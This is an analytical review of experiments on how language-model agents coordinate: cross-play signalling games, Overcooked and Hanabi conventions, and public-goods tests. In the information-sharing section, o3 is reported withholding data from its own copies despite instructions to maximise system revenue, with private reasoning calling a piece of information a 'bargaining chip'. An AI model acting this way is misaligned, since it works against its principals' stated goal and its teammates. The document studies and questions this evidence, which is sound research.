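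The prompts told each model to do well with unfamiliar partners. In the first set of tests, many pairs scored far below the guaranteed 5. When Gemini 3 Pro played Alice, it always used the light to mean "cat", so it succeeded with a copy of itself and did badly with others. In one failed game with GPT-5.2, the two models used opposite conventions, and each treated its own as the usual one in its written reasoning.

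A later set, in which two of the four models were newer, gave the following average scores.

| Alice | Grok 4.5 as Bob | Gemini 3.1 Pro as Bob | DeepSeek V3.2 as Bob | GPT-5.2 as Bob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 0 | 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −1 | 3 | 7 | −1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5 | 2 | −1 | 6 |

The diagonal cells average 4.5 and the other cells average 2.9. Each cell covers only five games, and turning one correct guess into a wrong one changes a cell's score by 4 points, so most of these differences could be due to chance. Gemini's row is an exception because it scored exactly 5 in every game as Alice, which is possible only if it removed the wall each time. That row's average describes Gemini alone, because its partners had nothing left to interpret. Gemini's scores as Bob range from 2 to 5 because they depend on what Alice did.

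Each model also chose moves without a partner, 100 times from the same fixed game state, such as Alice looking at a dog. Grok 4.1 Fast, Ministral-14B and Qwen3-Max-Thinking consistently turned the light on no matter which animal they saw. Because the light was on for every animal, it carried no information that a partner could have used.

A low cross-play score can also come from an agent with no working convention, such as Grok 4.1 Fast. Two agents with clashing conventions would each do well with their own copies, but Grok averaged −0.75 over 100 games with itself, about what it would have scored by guessing. Two much smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, chose the best policy for playing with strangers. They removed the wall as Alice and declined to guess from a signal as Bob.

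Small changes in wording shifted these choices even though the payoffs stayed the same. Replacing "light on" and "light off" with "red light" and "blue light" led the GPT models to remove the wall more often, and Qwen3-14B and OLMo to remove it less often.

The largest reported shift came from adding a sentence that said the partner was an identical copy of the model. GPT-5.2 had removed the wall in about 75% of samples, and with this sentence the rate fell to about 5%. Relying on a signal could be sensible here, since a copy should share any convention that the model uses consistently, and a shared convention earns 10. But GPT-5.2 turned the light on for both animals, so the partner could not use the light to tell them apart.

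More capable models did not reliably do better. GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall in only 6% to 11% of samples, depending on the reasoning setting. Claude Opus 5 removed it in none of the samples at the lowest reasoning setting and in 74% at the highest, so testing only one setting could have suggested either that it never removes the wall or that it usually does.

In another version, each model wrote a program covering both seats before the game. Pairs of programs from the same model could then be compared with pairs from different models, similar to the comparison between seeds and implementations.

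| Model that wrote the program | One program in both seats | Two programs by the same model | Programs by different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 9.58 | 9.54 | −3.03 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10.00 | 10.00 | −1.63 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.17 | −7.50 | 1.20 |
| Average of five models | 9.75 | 2.41 | −0.51 |

GPT-5.2 and Gemini each repeatedly used one convention, so testing either model only with itself would have revealed almost no problems. Claude's separate programs usually used conventions that didn't match, though the same-model results rest on three pairs per model. Many programs matched animals to signals by some ordering, such as alphabetical order or zero before one, but they didn't all use the same one. Alphabetical order also depends on the language, since the German "Hund" (dog) comes before "Katze" (cat).

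Finally, the researchers added a short general rule to the prompt, telling the model to check whether its signal could be swapped for an equivalent one and to avoid the signal if so. All 16 pairings of the four models in the later set then scored exactly 5. The models had been able to take the safe action all along, so their earlier scores reflected a choice rather than a lack of competence. The rule can lower scores when partners meet repeatedly. In a ten-round version, where a pair can agree on a signal early and use it afterwards, GPT-5.2's average with itself fell from 82.7 to 50 because it kept paying to reveal the answer.

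### When the partner leads somewhere new

An agent may also play badly with a partner, even when the two agree on every signal, because the partner leads it into situations it never met in training. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) describes this happening when people played the cooking game Overcooked with trained agents. If a person left plates on several counters, an agent might stand in a corner or keep picking up and putting down the same onion, even though it knew every step of the recipe.

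Agents can fail in cross-play even when the game has no conventions to learn. In one such game, Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses any one of several buttons. A numbered bulb then lights up in front of Bob, and whether the number is odd or even always identifies the animal, whichever button she pressed. Ten agents trained in self-play still failed with each other, because each Bob had learned to read only the bulbs that his own Alice used. An agent trained to respond to random button presses got perfect scores with all of them. The ten agents' failures would look just like incompatible conventions to someone who saw only the cross-play matrix.

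To measure this effect in Overcooked, Gessler and colleagues trained ten agents in the usual way and ten with more varied starting positions. For the second group the procedure was as follows:

1. Play games with every pairing of the ten agents.
2. Save every tenth state from those games.
3. Train each agent with its own partner as before, but start each episode from a randomly chosen saved state.
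4. Repeat this ten times during training.

Agents from different runs never trained together, so they could not develop a shared convention through practice. Gessler and colleagues then applied the same treatment to OvercookedV2, their redesigned version of the game, in which only one cook can see the recipe and has to communicate it. The table shows selected results.

| Kitchen | Usual training, self-play | Usual training, cross-play | Varied starts, self-play | Varied starts, cross-play |
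|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced Coordination (original) | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit (original) | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |
| Coordination Ring (original) | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Demo Cook Simple (V2) | 172 | 36 | 170 | 112 |
| Grounded Coordination Simple (V2) | 154 | −55 | 156 | −17 |
| Grounded Coordination Ring (V2) | 164 | −12 | 165 | −16 |

Gessler and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar states cause most of the gap in the original game. That fits the result in Forced Coordination, where the gap nearly vanished, better than the result in Coordination Ring, where 71 of the original 118 points remained. Those points could come from conventions or from states that the training still missed. The treatment depends on saved games among the same agents that are later tested together. It works as a diagnosis, but a developer who doesn't know an agent's future partners couldn't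 use it in this form.

In the Grounded Coordination kitchens, wider experience either barely improved cross-play or left it far below self-play. A cook in these kitchens can press a button that shows its partner the recipe, but doing so incurs a penalty. Agents trained in self-play avoided the penalty by using private signals, such as placing an ingredient on the middle counter, and an unfamiliar partner would then stall or keep delivering the wrong dish. In Demo Cook Simple, where the first cook's choice of ingredients conveys the recipe, varied starts tripled the cross-play score, so much of the failure had come from unfamiliar states even though the kitchen was built to require communication.

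### Tests that separate the two causes

Retraining is often impossible, particularly when the agent is a company's finished model. An evaluator can still add checks whose results should differ depending on whether the problem is incompatible conventions or poor teamwork.

| Added test | If the state is unfamiliar | If the conventions clash |
|---|---|---|
| Look for the failed state in records of the agent's self-play | It is rare or absent | It is common |
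| Restart from that state with the agent's own partner | The pair usually still fails | The pair usually recovers |
| Retrain with more varied states but no new partners | Cross-play rises | Cross-play stays low |
| Translate the partner's signals into the agent's convention | Little change if the rest of the state is still unfamiliar | The score approaches self-play |

None of these checks is decisive alone. A restarted game may still contain a signal from the original partner that the agent's own partner would also misread, so the evaluator should restart from a point where no signal is unanswered. Translation can also restore a score when the players' conventions don't conflict. In the game with the numbered bulbs, replacing an unfamiliar bulb with a familiar one would restore Bob's score, although he and Alice had no conflicting conventions. The first check resolves that case, because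 the unfamiliar bulb would be missing from Bob's records.

Cat and Dog is small enough to largely avoid the confound. Bob can see only a light that is on, a light that is off, or the animal itself, and the prompt describes all three. If Bob guesses wrong after seeing the light, it is probably not because the situation was unfamiliar.

Confirming that two conventions clash doesn't identify either one. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026) measures conventions in Hanabi directly from the record of play. For each card played, the method calculates the exact probability that the play fails, given only the literal content of the hints and the cards in view. It averages this probability over many plays and subtracts the actual failure rate. A large positive result, which the paper calls the convention gap, suggests that the players read more into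 the hints than their literal content. It isn't proof, because a partner who simply tends to hint at playable cards would also produce a gap.

They applied this to a series of Hanabi programs whose first level reads hints literally and whose later levels can read more into them. When a fifth-level program played a card immediately after a colour hint about it, the literal failure rate was 41.1% and the actual rate was 0.8%, so the hint evidently meant "play this". Experienced human players on one website used a different convention, in which a colour hint about one card tells the partner to play another card that no hint has touched. Those plays had a literal failure rate of 69.6% and an actual rate of 5.7%. The programs almost never made such plays, so a program and a human from that website would probably make mistakes with this kind of hint if paired together.

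The measure also separates conventions from skill. The fifth-level programs averaged 24.16 points per game and the people 18.52, but the people had the larger convention gap, at 26.2 percentage points compared with the programs' 21.7.

To measure how much a convention contributes to the score, Fukushima and Puphal forbade the programs to make a certain type of play and compared the loss with that from blocking equally frequent plays at random. Blocking the type that contributed most to the convention gap lowered the score by 0.39 points per game, but random blocking lowered it by 0.27, so most of the loss came from general disruption. The losses from blocking each of the top eight types separately added up to 0.77 points, while blocking all eight together lowered the score by 1.84. When only one type was blocked, the programs could often convey or act on the same information another way,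 for instance by playing the hinted card a turn later. An evaluator who blocks a single signal and sees little change should therefore block its likely substitutes before concluding that the agents didn't depend on it.

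## Automating one side of an exchange to separate unwilling from unable

In the game that Yadav and colleagues built, an agent asks for a piece of information by name and the holder either sends it or doesn't, so agents can't clash over what a signal means. A group can still do badly because its members are unwilling to share, or because they lose track of requests and leave finished work unsubmitted. To separate these explanations, the researchers kept every agent playing but had software make one kind of move for all of them. This differs from using a scripted partner, which replaces a participant completely.

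### The game

Ten copies of one model play for 20 rounds, taking turns in random order within each round. Each starts with its own share of 100 pieces of information, such as a department's budget or a quarter's sales figures. Every agent always has two tasks, and each task requires four random pieces. When an agent submits a finished task, it earns $10,000 and gets a new one. It can't drop an unfinished task.

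An agent loses nothing by sharing. It keeps its own copy, can send as many messages as it likes, and can look up who holds each piece in a public directory. But it also gains nothing, so an agent that cared only about its own earnings would have no reason either to share or to refuse. The prompt therefore tells each agent to cooperate and maximise the whole system's revenue, which gives it a reason to share. An agent may also send a false value, which halves the revenue from the recipient's task without penalising the sender.

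To find the ceiling, the researchers wrote a program that asks every listed holder for every missing piece, answers every request truthfully, and submits each task as soon as it can. A task then takes two rounds, one to collect the pieces and one to submit. Twenty rounds allow ten such cycles, so ten agents with two tasks each should finish 10 × 2 × 10 = 200 tasks. The program averaged 204 because copies of the pieces spread over time, so agents sometimes already hold what a new task needs.

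There were four conditions:

- **Baseline.** The model makes every decision.
- **Automated requesting.** Each round, software asks the listed holders for every piece that an agent lacks. The model decides which requests to answer and when to submit.
- **Automated fulfilment.** Software truthfully answers every request. The model decides what to ask for and when to submit.
- **Perfect play.** The program makes every decision.

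The table gives each group's output as a percentage of the 204-task ceiling, averaged over five runs. The last column, which is not in the paper, is the product of the two automated scores.

| Model | Baseline | Automated requesting | Automated fulfilment | Product of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 50.4% | 17.2% | 92.1% | 15.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6% | 18.6% | 95.3% | 17.7% |
| o3 | 16.9% | 15.2% | 94.9% | 14.4% |
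| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8% | 70.5% | 75.5% | 53.2% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8% | 30.1% | 14.4% | 4.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7% | 90.7% | 80.3% | 72.8% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 78.9% | 99.1% | 89.2% | 88.4% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 30.5% | 86.4% | 25.6% | 22.1% |

All eight models date from 2025, so their scores are weak evidence about current models. The design and the reasoning behind it will stay relevant longer.

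Yadav and colleagues focus on the first three rows. These groups came close to the ceiling when answers were automated, so the models could evidently ask for pieces and submit tasks, but they finished less than a fifth of the possible tasks when requests were automated. Yadav and colleagues conclude that this shortfall "directly evidences withholding or delayed sending". In their summary for general readers, they use stronger language and describe many of the models as refusing to help.

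### Two models that got worse with perfect requests

As in the earlier ask-and-answer example, the product in the last column should be close to the baseline if a model handles each side equally well whoever handles the other. For six of the eight models it is within 10 points. For o3-mini it is 35 points too low, and for GPT-5-mini 21. (Group output is not a simple success rate, so this is only a rough check.)

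A clearer sign of a problem is that o3-mini's output fell from 102.8 tasks to 35.0 when software made the requests. Better requests should never reduce a group's output if its answering habits stay the same. A stable unwillingness to share would have kept output low at baseline too, but o3-mini answered 94.6% of requests there.

In the paper's full results, each cell gives the baseline figure followed by the figure under automated requesting. "Ready tasks" are tasks for which an agent already holds all four pieces.

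| Model | Tasks finished | Requests answered | Ready tasks submitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 102.8, then 35.0 | 94.6%, then 76.5% | 95.4%, then 60.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 78.7, then 38.0 | 45.4%, then 65.0% | 95.1%, then 70.5% |
| o3 | 34.4, then 31.0 | 60.1%, then 61.7% | 44.6%, then 42.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 93.5, then 143.8 | 52.0%, then 95.7% | 89.6%, then 90.2% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 62.2, then 176.2 | 65.9%, then 93.8% | 67.9%, then 92.7% |

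The last column is a problem for the paper's inference. When requests are automated, the model still has to submit tasks itself, and an agent that holds four pieces and doesn't submit them isn't withholding anything from other agents. With automated answers, o3-mini submitted every ready task, so it was able to do so. Something about the automated requests seems to have interfered with submission.

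Slow submission probably explains only part of the fall. Ten agents with two tasks each can have at most 20 ready tasks left when the game ends, and adding all 20 would bring o3-mini to 55, still far below 102.8. The full cost is somewhat higher, because a ready task that sits for three rounds also keeps a new one from arriving. (The submission rate probably counts such a task once for every round it waits. If it counted each task once, o3's baseline figures would imply about 43 leftover tasks, more than the game allows.)

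GPT-5-mini's output halved even though it answered a larger share of requests than at baseline. The way the software sends requests may partly explain this. Each request goes to every listed holder, so once three agents have a piece, all three get the request, but only one needs to reply and the others can ignore it without harm. In a version with 20 agents, the perfect-play program answered only 85% of requests and still reached its ceiling of 400 tasks. The share of requests answered is therefore a poor measure of withholding, whether it is high or low.

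### More messages, and different ones

Automated requesting changes the number of messages a model has to handle. In the first round, each agent lacks about seven of the eight pieces for its two tasks, so the software sends only about 72 requests, or seven per agent. But it repeats every unanswered request the next round and adds new recipients as copies spread.

Multiplying messages per task by tasks gives a rough message total for each run. For o3-mini, the total rises from about 450 at baseline to 815 under automated requesting, which is consistent with the extra load having hurt it. For GPT-5-mini, the total stays near 820. These totals may leave out the software's own requests, though, because Gemini-2.5-Pro's group used only 3.1 messages per task under automated requesting, while the perfect-play program, which asks in the same way, used 7.7.

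It is uncertain whether this kind of load could do so much damage. In *The Inbox as a Coordination Primitive for LLM Agent Societies*, Sreedhar, Chari and colleagues (2026) had an agent organise up to 20 meetings at once, each with five invitees, and measured how often it proposed times that someone had already rejected. With 20 meetings and a small memory that dropped the oldest messages, it did so 97% of the time. With the whole history in its prompt, the rate was about 11%, almost as good as when software gave it only the messages it needed. This suggests that the model, GPT-5.6 Terra, had trouble because messages were missing rather than because the history was long. In Yadav and colleagues' game, the prompt includes the agent's message history, so lost context is a less likely explanation unless the software trimmed that history. But o3-mini is a much older model and may have found long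 prompts harder. Sreedhar and colleagues also report that the agent did do worse with long histories in an earlier version of their experiment, but that this effect disappeared once they corrected the instructions.

The 20-agent version of the game is a weaker test of load than it appears. Yadav and colleagues report that, with twice as many agents, o3-mini's submission rate fell from 95.4% to 46.8% and Gemini-2.5-Pro's from 99.8% to 73.2%, and they take this as a sign of strain. But the 20-agent figures use a different measure, the group's output divided by 400 tasks. On that measure, the 10-agent figures are 51.4% and 80.5%, so the real declines are about 5 and 7 points. Doubling the group also doesn't double the requests each agent receives, since twice as many agents share the extra demand.

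The software's requests may also differ in kind from the ones that models write. In a sample prompt from the paper, agents trade information. One offers sales data that another needs and asks for a department's budget in return. A model that shares mainly through such trades could stall when requests come without an offer. Stalling for this reason would reflect the model's disposition, but it would differ from unwillingness to help.

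A model can also choose what to ask for first. Suppose an agent needs four pieces for each of its two tasks, and its partners will send only four pieces this round. If it asks for one task's pieces, the four that arrive complete that task. If software asks for all eight and a random four arrive, the chance that they complete either task is 2 in 70, or about 3%. Automated requesting is ideal when partners answer every request, but it may work worse than the model's own requests when they answer only some.

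### How missing answers compound

A task needs all four pieces, so modest gaps in answering can do a lot of damage. If each piece arrives with probability 0.65, which is GPT-5-mini's answering rate under automated requesting, all four arrive with probability

0.65 × 0.65 × 0.65 × 0.65 ≈ 0.18

This simplifies the game, because the software repeats its requests each round. If each repeat has an independent 0.65 chance of success, all four pieces arrive within two rounds 59% of the time and within three rounds 84% of the time. The average wait is about 2.5 rounds instead of one, so a group that otherwise played perfectly would finish roughly 110 tasks, a little over half the ceiling.

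GPT-5-mini's group finished 38, so scattered, independent lapses can't account for its result. Slow submission would explain some of the gap. The same requests may also have gone unanswered round after round while others got several redundant replies. Either deliberate refusal or a habit of answering only the newest messages would produce that pattern.

### The case for withholding

The evidence for deliberate withholding is much stronger for o3 than for the other two models. o3's output was about equally low regardless of who made the requests, so it can be explained without a side effect of the automation. More evidence comes from the private thoughts each agent recorded before acting. Yadav and colleagues searched 8,807 of these for phrases about withholding, leverage or putting the agent's own tasks first. They found such phrases in 39.3% of o3's thoughts, 8.1% of GPT-5-mini's and none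 of Gemini-2.5-Pro's or Claude Sonnet 4's. In one, o3 wrote that a piece of information "will be a great bargaining chip".

The search was crude, since one pattern matches the word "leverage" even in a harmless sentence about leveraging the directory. Each prompt also repeats the agent's earlier thoughts, so a single remark about bargaining may recur through the rest of a run. The paper's statement that the environment had no financial framing is hard to accept, because the prompt shows every agent a "Revenue Board" listing each agent's earnings. Still, 39% against zero under the same prompt is a large difference, and the quoted examples are clear enough.

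By contrast, only 0.1% of o3-mini's thoughts contained such language. The runs behind that figure averaged 27.2 tasks, compared with 102.8 at baseline, so they can't be the baseline runs in the main results. They look more like its poor runs under automated requesting. If they are, o3-mini's output collapsed while it wrote almost nothing about holding back. The paper describes the thoughts as confirming deliberate choices in the models it had identified as uncooperative, but o3-mini's thoughts don't confirm this. A model may still withhold without saying so.

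Yadav and colleagues then tried three remedies without automation. The first spelled out the best policy in the prompt (ask for what you need, send what others ask for, submit at once). The second paid the sender $1,000 for each piece shared, a tenth of a task's value. The third hid the revenue board, public system messages and the agent's own past thoughts. The table shows the change in output from baseline.

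| Model | Explicit instructions | Sharing bonus | Hidden information |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | +25.3% | +19.6% | +29.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | +99.3% | +74.5% | +48.8% |
| o3 | +82.6% | +190.7% | +22.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | +78.0% | +46.8% | +26.2% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | +64.4% | +20.3% | +113.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +5.9% | −4.7% | −15.0% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | +2.4% | +1.1% | +0.5% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | +20.6% | +9.6% | +3.5% |

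The bonus nearly tripled o3's output, from 34.4 tasks to 100. A bonus would do little for an agent that could not find or send the right piece, so this result favours classing o3 as uncooperative. o3 is also the only model for which the bonus worked better than the instructions. Instructions worked better for GPT-5-mini and o3-mini, which the decomposition also classes as uncooperative. The paper is inconsistent about GPT-5-mini, listing it among the cooperation failures when discussing automation and among the competence-limited models when discussing instructions.

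Even o3's results are mixed. With the bonus, the share of requests it answered rose only from 60.1% to 68.6%, while its submission rate rose from 44.6% to 77.4%. With instructions, the answered share fell to 56.5%, yet output rose by 82.6%. If o3 had only been reluctant to send, the answered share should have changed most. The bonus also signals that sending matters, in addition to rewarding it, and an explicit order to send might persuade a reluctant model as well as help a confused one. Neither remedy isolates a cause, but together they make it hard to believe that o3 was merely incompetent.

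The effect of hiding information is even harder to interpret. Doing so removed the scoreboard, which might reduce rivalry, but it also shortened the prompt, which might help a model that was losing track.

### Later models and other kinds of inability

Nobody appears to have repeated the decomposition on newer models. The closest later studies use other tasks, though one is relevant to the paper's claim that capability does not predict cooperation. The paper bases that claim on a correlation of 0.16 between baseline output and a general ranking of the eight models. With so few models, the 95% interval is about −0.6 to 0.8, so the true correlation could be strongly positive or strongly negative.

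In *The Collaboration Tax*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on 32 puzzles. They gave a model the whole puzzle, then gave two copies of it half each and let them talk. The weakest models lost about half of their solo score when split, and the loss shrank steadily as capability rose. Each pair gave one joint answer for one joint score, so the copies had no separate earnings to compare or bargain over. This may be why more capable models did better here and o3 did so badly in the revenue game. Adding prompt reminders, such as to ask the partner for missing facts and to check its answer, closed a substantial part of the gap between solo and paired scores.

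"Unable" can also mean not knowing whom to ask. Yadav and colleagues' directory rules this out, but most real networks have no such list. In *DecArena* (Cheng, Rokhlenko and colleagues, 2026), agents can talk only to their neighbours, and the tools a task needs may belong to agents several steps away. Groups running Qwen3.8 27B completed 5.2% of tasks, and telling them to seek and offer help raised this only to 7.8%. Telling the first agent who owned each tool and the shortest route to it raised success to 33.6%, and a fixed rule that passed every request to all neighbours raised it to 40.6%. Information about where to go thus helped far more than encouragement, although an observer might have called the original groups uncooperative. The fixed rule is also a partial automation, since it replaces the agents' decision to forward a request, but it used many more messages than the direct route.

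Automated fulfilment, like any oracle partner, never gives wrong or late answers. *Beyond Perfect Teammates* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how models handle such answers. One live agent had to collect facts from colleagues, all played by a second language model that was instructed how to reply. With reliable colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 98.7% of the tasks and Claude Opus 5 solved 96.7%. When one colleague first replied with a figure for the wrong place or period, GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate fell to 45.8% and Opus 5's to 90.7%. In more than half of those runs, GPT-5.6 Sol never asked for a correction.

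When one colleague didn't reply to the first request, GPT-5.6 Sol still solved 97.4%, but the smaller Muse-Glimmer-30B dropped from 99.1% to 51.9%. Some of the gap between o3's baseline score and its score under automated fulfilment could therefore come from askers following up poorly, as well as from holders not replying.

### Conditions that would settle it

Three additions to the original design would separate the remaining explanations.

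| Added condition | If the model withholds | If something else is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Software asks, but no more often than the model did at baseline | Output stays low | Output recovers if message load was the cause |
| Software asks and also submits every ready task | Output stays low | Output recovers if slow submission was the cause |
| One live model among nine scripted agents | It leaves requests unanswered even when it receives few | It answers nearly everything when requests are few |

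For the first condition, the evaluator can count how many requests each agent received per round in the model's baseline runs and have the software send the same number, asking for pieces that the agents currently need. Varying the number between runs would be better still, since any effect of load should grow with the number of requests. The wording should also vary. Half of the requests could offer something in return, to test whether the model shares only as part of a swap.

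Automating submission is easy, and it makes output depend only on whether the pieces arrive. It could also free the model to spend its turn answering, so any gain in output might come partly from better answering. Reporting answers and output separately would show whether it did.

Putting one live model among nine scripted agents mainly helps the evaluator attribute a failure to share to a particular agent. With ten live copies, an agent that stops sharing may be reacting to another copy that stopped first, and the group average doesn't show which one started it. Nine scripts that always ask, answer and submit correctly remove that provocation. The evaluator should then score the live model on the requests it answers and not on group output, which can fall sharply when one agent refuses to share. Suppose the live model never shares its ten pieces. About 35% of the other agents' tasks need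 at least one of those pieces, and an agent can't drop a task, so each of their 18 task slots finishes fewer than two tasks on average before getting stuck on one that can't be completed. The group would complete about 53 tasks instead of 204, a loss almost as large as with ten copies of o3.

The first round is the easiest to interpret because only one agent holds each piece at that point, so no request is redundant, and neither side has a history to react to.

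*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) used the one-live-model design with newer models. The tested model can earn a small reward by answering an easy question of its own, or give that up and pay to find out which of another agent's options is unsafe. Scripted partners guarantee that the team succeeds if the model pays for this information and fails if it doesn't, so the model has no reason to doubt that its help will be used. Malenfant varied the price and the model's share of the team reward, and asked separately which choice would earn the model more.

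The models answered that question almost perfectly, which rules out confusion about the payoffs, but they behaved very differently from each other. GPT-5.6 Sol always paid when the price was slightly below what it stood to gain and never paid when it was slightly above. Anthropic's Fable 5 paid in 97.9% of the decisions where helping left it worse off. But with live partners, who were not guaranteed to do their part, Fable 5 paid in 55.6% of cases when the information was free apart from the lost reward, and in none at the highest price.

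## Using choices that cannot pay to separate preference from habit or confusion

When Fable 5 paid to help its team at a loss to itself, the team gained something, so generosity could explain the payment. An evaluator can rule out generosity by scripting the partners so that a cooperative act helps nobody. Any cooperation that remains needs another explanation, such as habit, a mistake about the rules, or a wish to do what the instructions seem to ask for.

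Economists call a choice *dominated* if it leaves the chooser worse off than another available choice would, whatever the others do. An ordinary gift fits this definition if only the giver's own money counts, so this test also requires that the choice bring no benefit to any other player.

### People who give to computers

Economists first used this method on people. *Revisiting Kindness and Confusion in Public Goods Experiments* (Houser and Kurzban, 2002) used a public goods game in which four players each received 50 tokens a round for ten rounds. Players earned one cent for each token they kept. A token put in the common pot paid half a cent to each of the four players, so contributing it cost the giver half a cent and earned the other three a total of 1.5 cents.

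Twenty students played in groups of four. Another 32 each played with three computer players and knew it. Every round, the experimenters told these students how much the computers would give and reminded them that their own choice could not change it. The computers' total followed the average in the human groups, scaled down from four players to three. When the other players were computers, giving a token still cost the student half a cent, but nobody else gained.

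The students gave 52.8% of their tokens in groups with humans and 28.6% in groups with computers. Houser and Kurzban attribute all giving in the computer groups to confusion. Since 28.6 is 54% of 52.8, they conclude that confusion accounts for about half of the giving in human groups.

That calculation assumes that people are equally confused in both conditions, which the round-by-round figures make doubtful. From the first round to the last, giving fell from 62% to 51% in human groups and from 46% to 14% with computers. The gap, which is supposed to measure social motives, therefore grew from 16 points to 37. Social motives are unlikely to have more than doubled in half an hour while total giving fell. A simpler explanation is that the students playing with computers worked out the game sooner. Houser and Kurzban acknowledge that their computer condition may have made the incentives clearer,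 in which case 54% is too low. It could also be too high, because some students may have wanted to save the experimenters money or avoid looking greedy, or may not have believed the instructions.

Earlier, Andreoni's *Cooperation in Public-Goods Experiments* (1995) kept the human partners but paid players by rank, with $0.95 for whoever gave least and $0.87 for the next. Giving could not increase the total payout, but it moved other players up the ranking, so altruism could still explain some of the giving. Andreoni found confusion and kindness about equally important in explaining cooperation. Bayer, Renner and Sausgruber (2008), in a comment on Houser and Kurzban's paper, withheld the information players needed to understand the game. Learning under those conditions explained 41% of the change in contributions over time, whereas Houser and Kurzban had attributed the whole decline to falling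 confusion.

### Is the remainder really confusion?

Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West (2016), in *Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments*, applied the idea to a more detailed measure, in which participants state how much they would give for each possible average contribution by the others. With human groupmates, about half are *conditional cooperators*, who give more when others give more, and economists had taken this as a sign of fairness. People divided into the same types when their groupmates were computers. Those who misunderstood how to earn the most tended to give more, and the standard control questions did not guarantee understanding.

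Critics objected that participants may not have known who, if anyone, would collect the computers' earnings. Katuščák and Miklánek (2022), in *What drives conditional cooperation in public good games?*, avoided this problem by using only human groups. In one treatment, participants could make their contribution depend only on the average of three random numbers unrelated to their groupmates' contributions. Contributions still rose with that average, about two-thirds as steeply as they rose with groupmates' real contributions. In a follow-up where each participant saw only one version, the rise was 59% as steep, or 45% among people who clearly understood the instructions. Contributions still benefited real people, so these results explain why giving followed the random average but not why anyone gave at all.

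In *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) made participants pass a quiz before playing. Participants then gave more to humans than to computers and divided into different types in the two conditions. The researchers suggest that those who gave to computers were mainly following a social norm. At most 4% of participants misunderstood the game, according to the researchers' own comprehension question.

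Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, reply that 74% of the participants in one of the two studies failed the 2016 comprehension question after passing the quiz. Wang and colleagues asked how much to give to earn the most when the others have given 30, whereas the 2016 question asks whether that amount depends on what the others give. (It doesn't, because giving zero always earns the most.) Someone who wrongly thinks groupmates can react within the round could get Wang and colleagues' question right and the 2016 question wrong.

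Fosgaard and Wengström (2024) add in *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior* that the experiment had no comparison group with ordinary instructions, so it can't show that better instructions removed the confusion. Wang and colleagues replied that experimenters should minimise confusion rather than use it to explain cooperation.

Evidence from other experiments is mixed. In *Cooperation and confusion in public goods games*, telling players which choices would earn the most for themselves and for the group had no significant effect on how much they gave. In *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games*, giving declined most when players saw their own earnings, whether or not they also saw what others gave. One would expect this if players were still learning how to earn more.

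These experiments are good evidence that some giving has nothing to do with the partners' welfare, but much weaker evidence that confusion explains the rest, because a social norm or a wish to please the experimenter would look the same. Mistakes also look like kindness in this game, since the most profitable contribution is zero and any mistake means giving more. Cognition and Culture's *A deflationary approach to economic games* describes work in which Kümmerli and colleagues argued that a reluctance to choose extreme options can explain cooperation in these games.

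### A target that one player cannot affect

In *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (October 2026), Huynh, Pham and colleagues gave five language models two kinds of opportunity to make useless contributions. They chose models that a company might run in large numbers: Grok 4.20, Qwen3-235B, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.

Six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every player gives 0, 2 or 4 units to a shared pool, and everyone then sees what each player gave. If the pool reaches 120 by the end, players keep what they have left. If it falls short, a single draw for the whole group decides whether they all lose what they have left, which happens with probability p. Players never get their contributions back. The "fair share", an equal split of the target, is 20 units per player, or 2 per round.

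Each player expects to keep 40(1 − p) if nobody gives anything, and keeps 20 for certain if everyone gives 20. These amounts are equal when the risk p is ½, so the group does best by giving nothing when p is below ½ and by giving exactly enough to reach the target when p is above ½.

In the scripted games, one model played with five partners that all followed the same rule. The prompt did not tell the model that they were scripted. The model's best response follows from the rules:

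- **Partners always give 0.** The model can add at most 40, so the pool can't reach 120. If the model gives x, it expects to keep (1 − p)(40 − x), which is largest when x is 0.
- **Partners always give 4.** They add 200 by themselves, so the group succeeds anyway. The model keeps 40 − x, which is again largest when x is 0.
- **Partners always give 2.** They add 100, so the model's contribution decides the outcome. Giving 20 leaves it with 20, and giving nothing leaves it with 40(1 − p) on average. It should therefore give nothing when p is below ½ and 20 when p is above ½.
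- **Partners copy the group.** Each gives 2 first, and then whichever allowed amount is nearest to the average of the other five players' last moves. Four of those five are scripts giving 2, so if the model gives a, the average is (8 + a)/5. This is 1.6, 2 or 2.4, and the nearest allowed amount is always 2.

The copying partners therefore never react to the model, although their rule allows it. An evaluator who wants a reactive partner should check that the focal agent can change its moves.

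To confirm these answers, Huynh and colleagues had a program try all 59,049 possible sequences of ten moves.

### Mostly the fair share

The five models played 1,000 scripted games at five levels of risk from 0.1 to 0.9. In 186 of them, the model earned as much as possible. In each of those games, 20 was a best response and the model gave exactly 20 every time. The model gave something in all 1,000 games.

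The figure of 186 makes the models look less responsive than they were. In 700 of the games, the only perfect response was to give 0 every round, and no model ever opened with 0, so none of those games could be perfect. In the other 300, the models played perfectly 62% of the time. A program that gave 2 every round without reading the prompt would have scored 300 out of 1,000.

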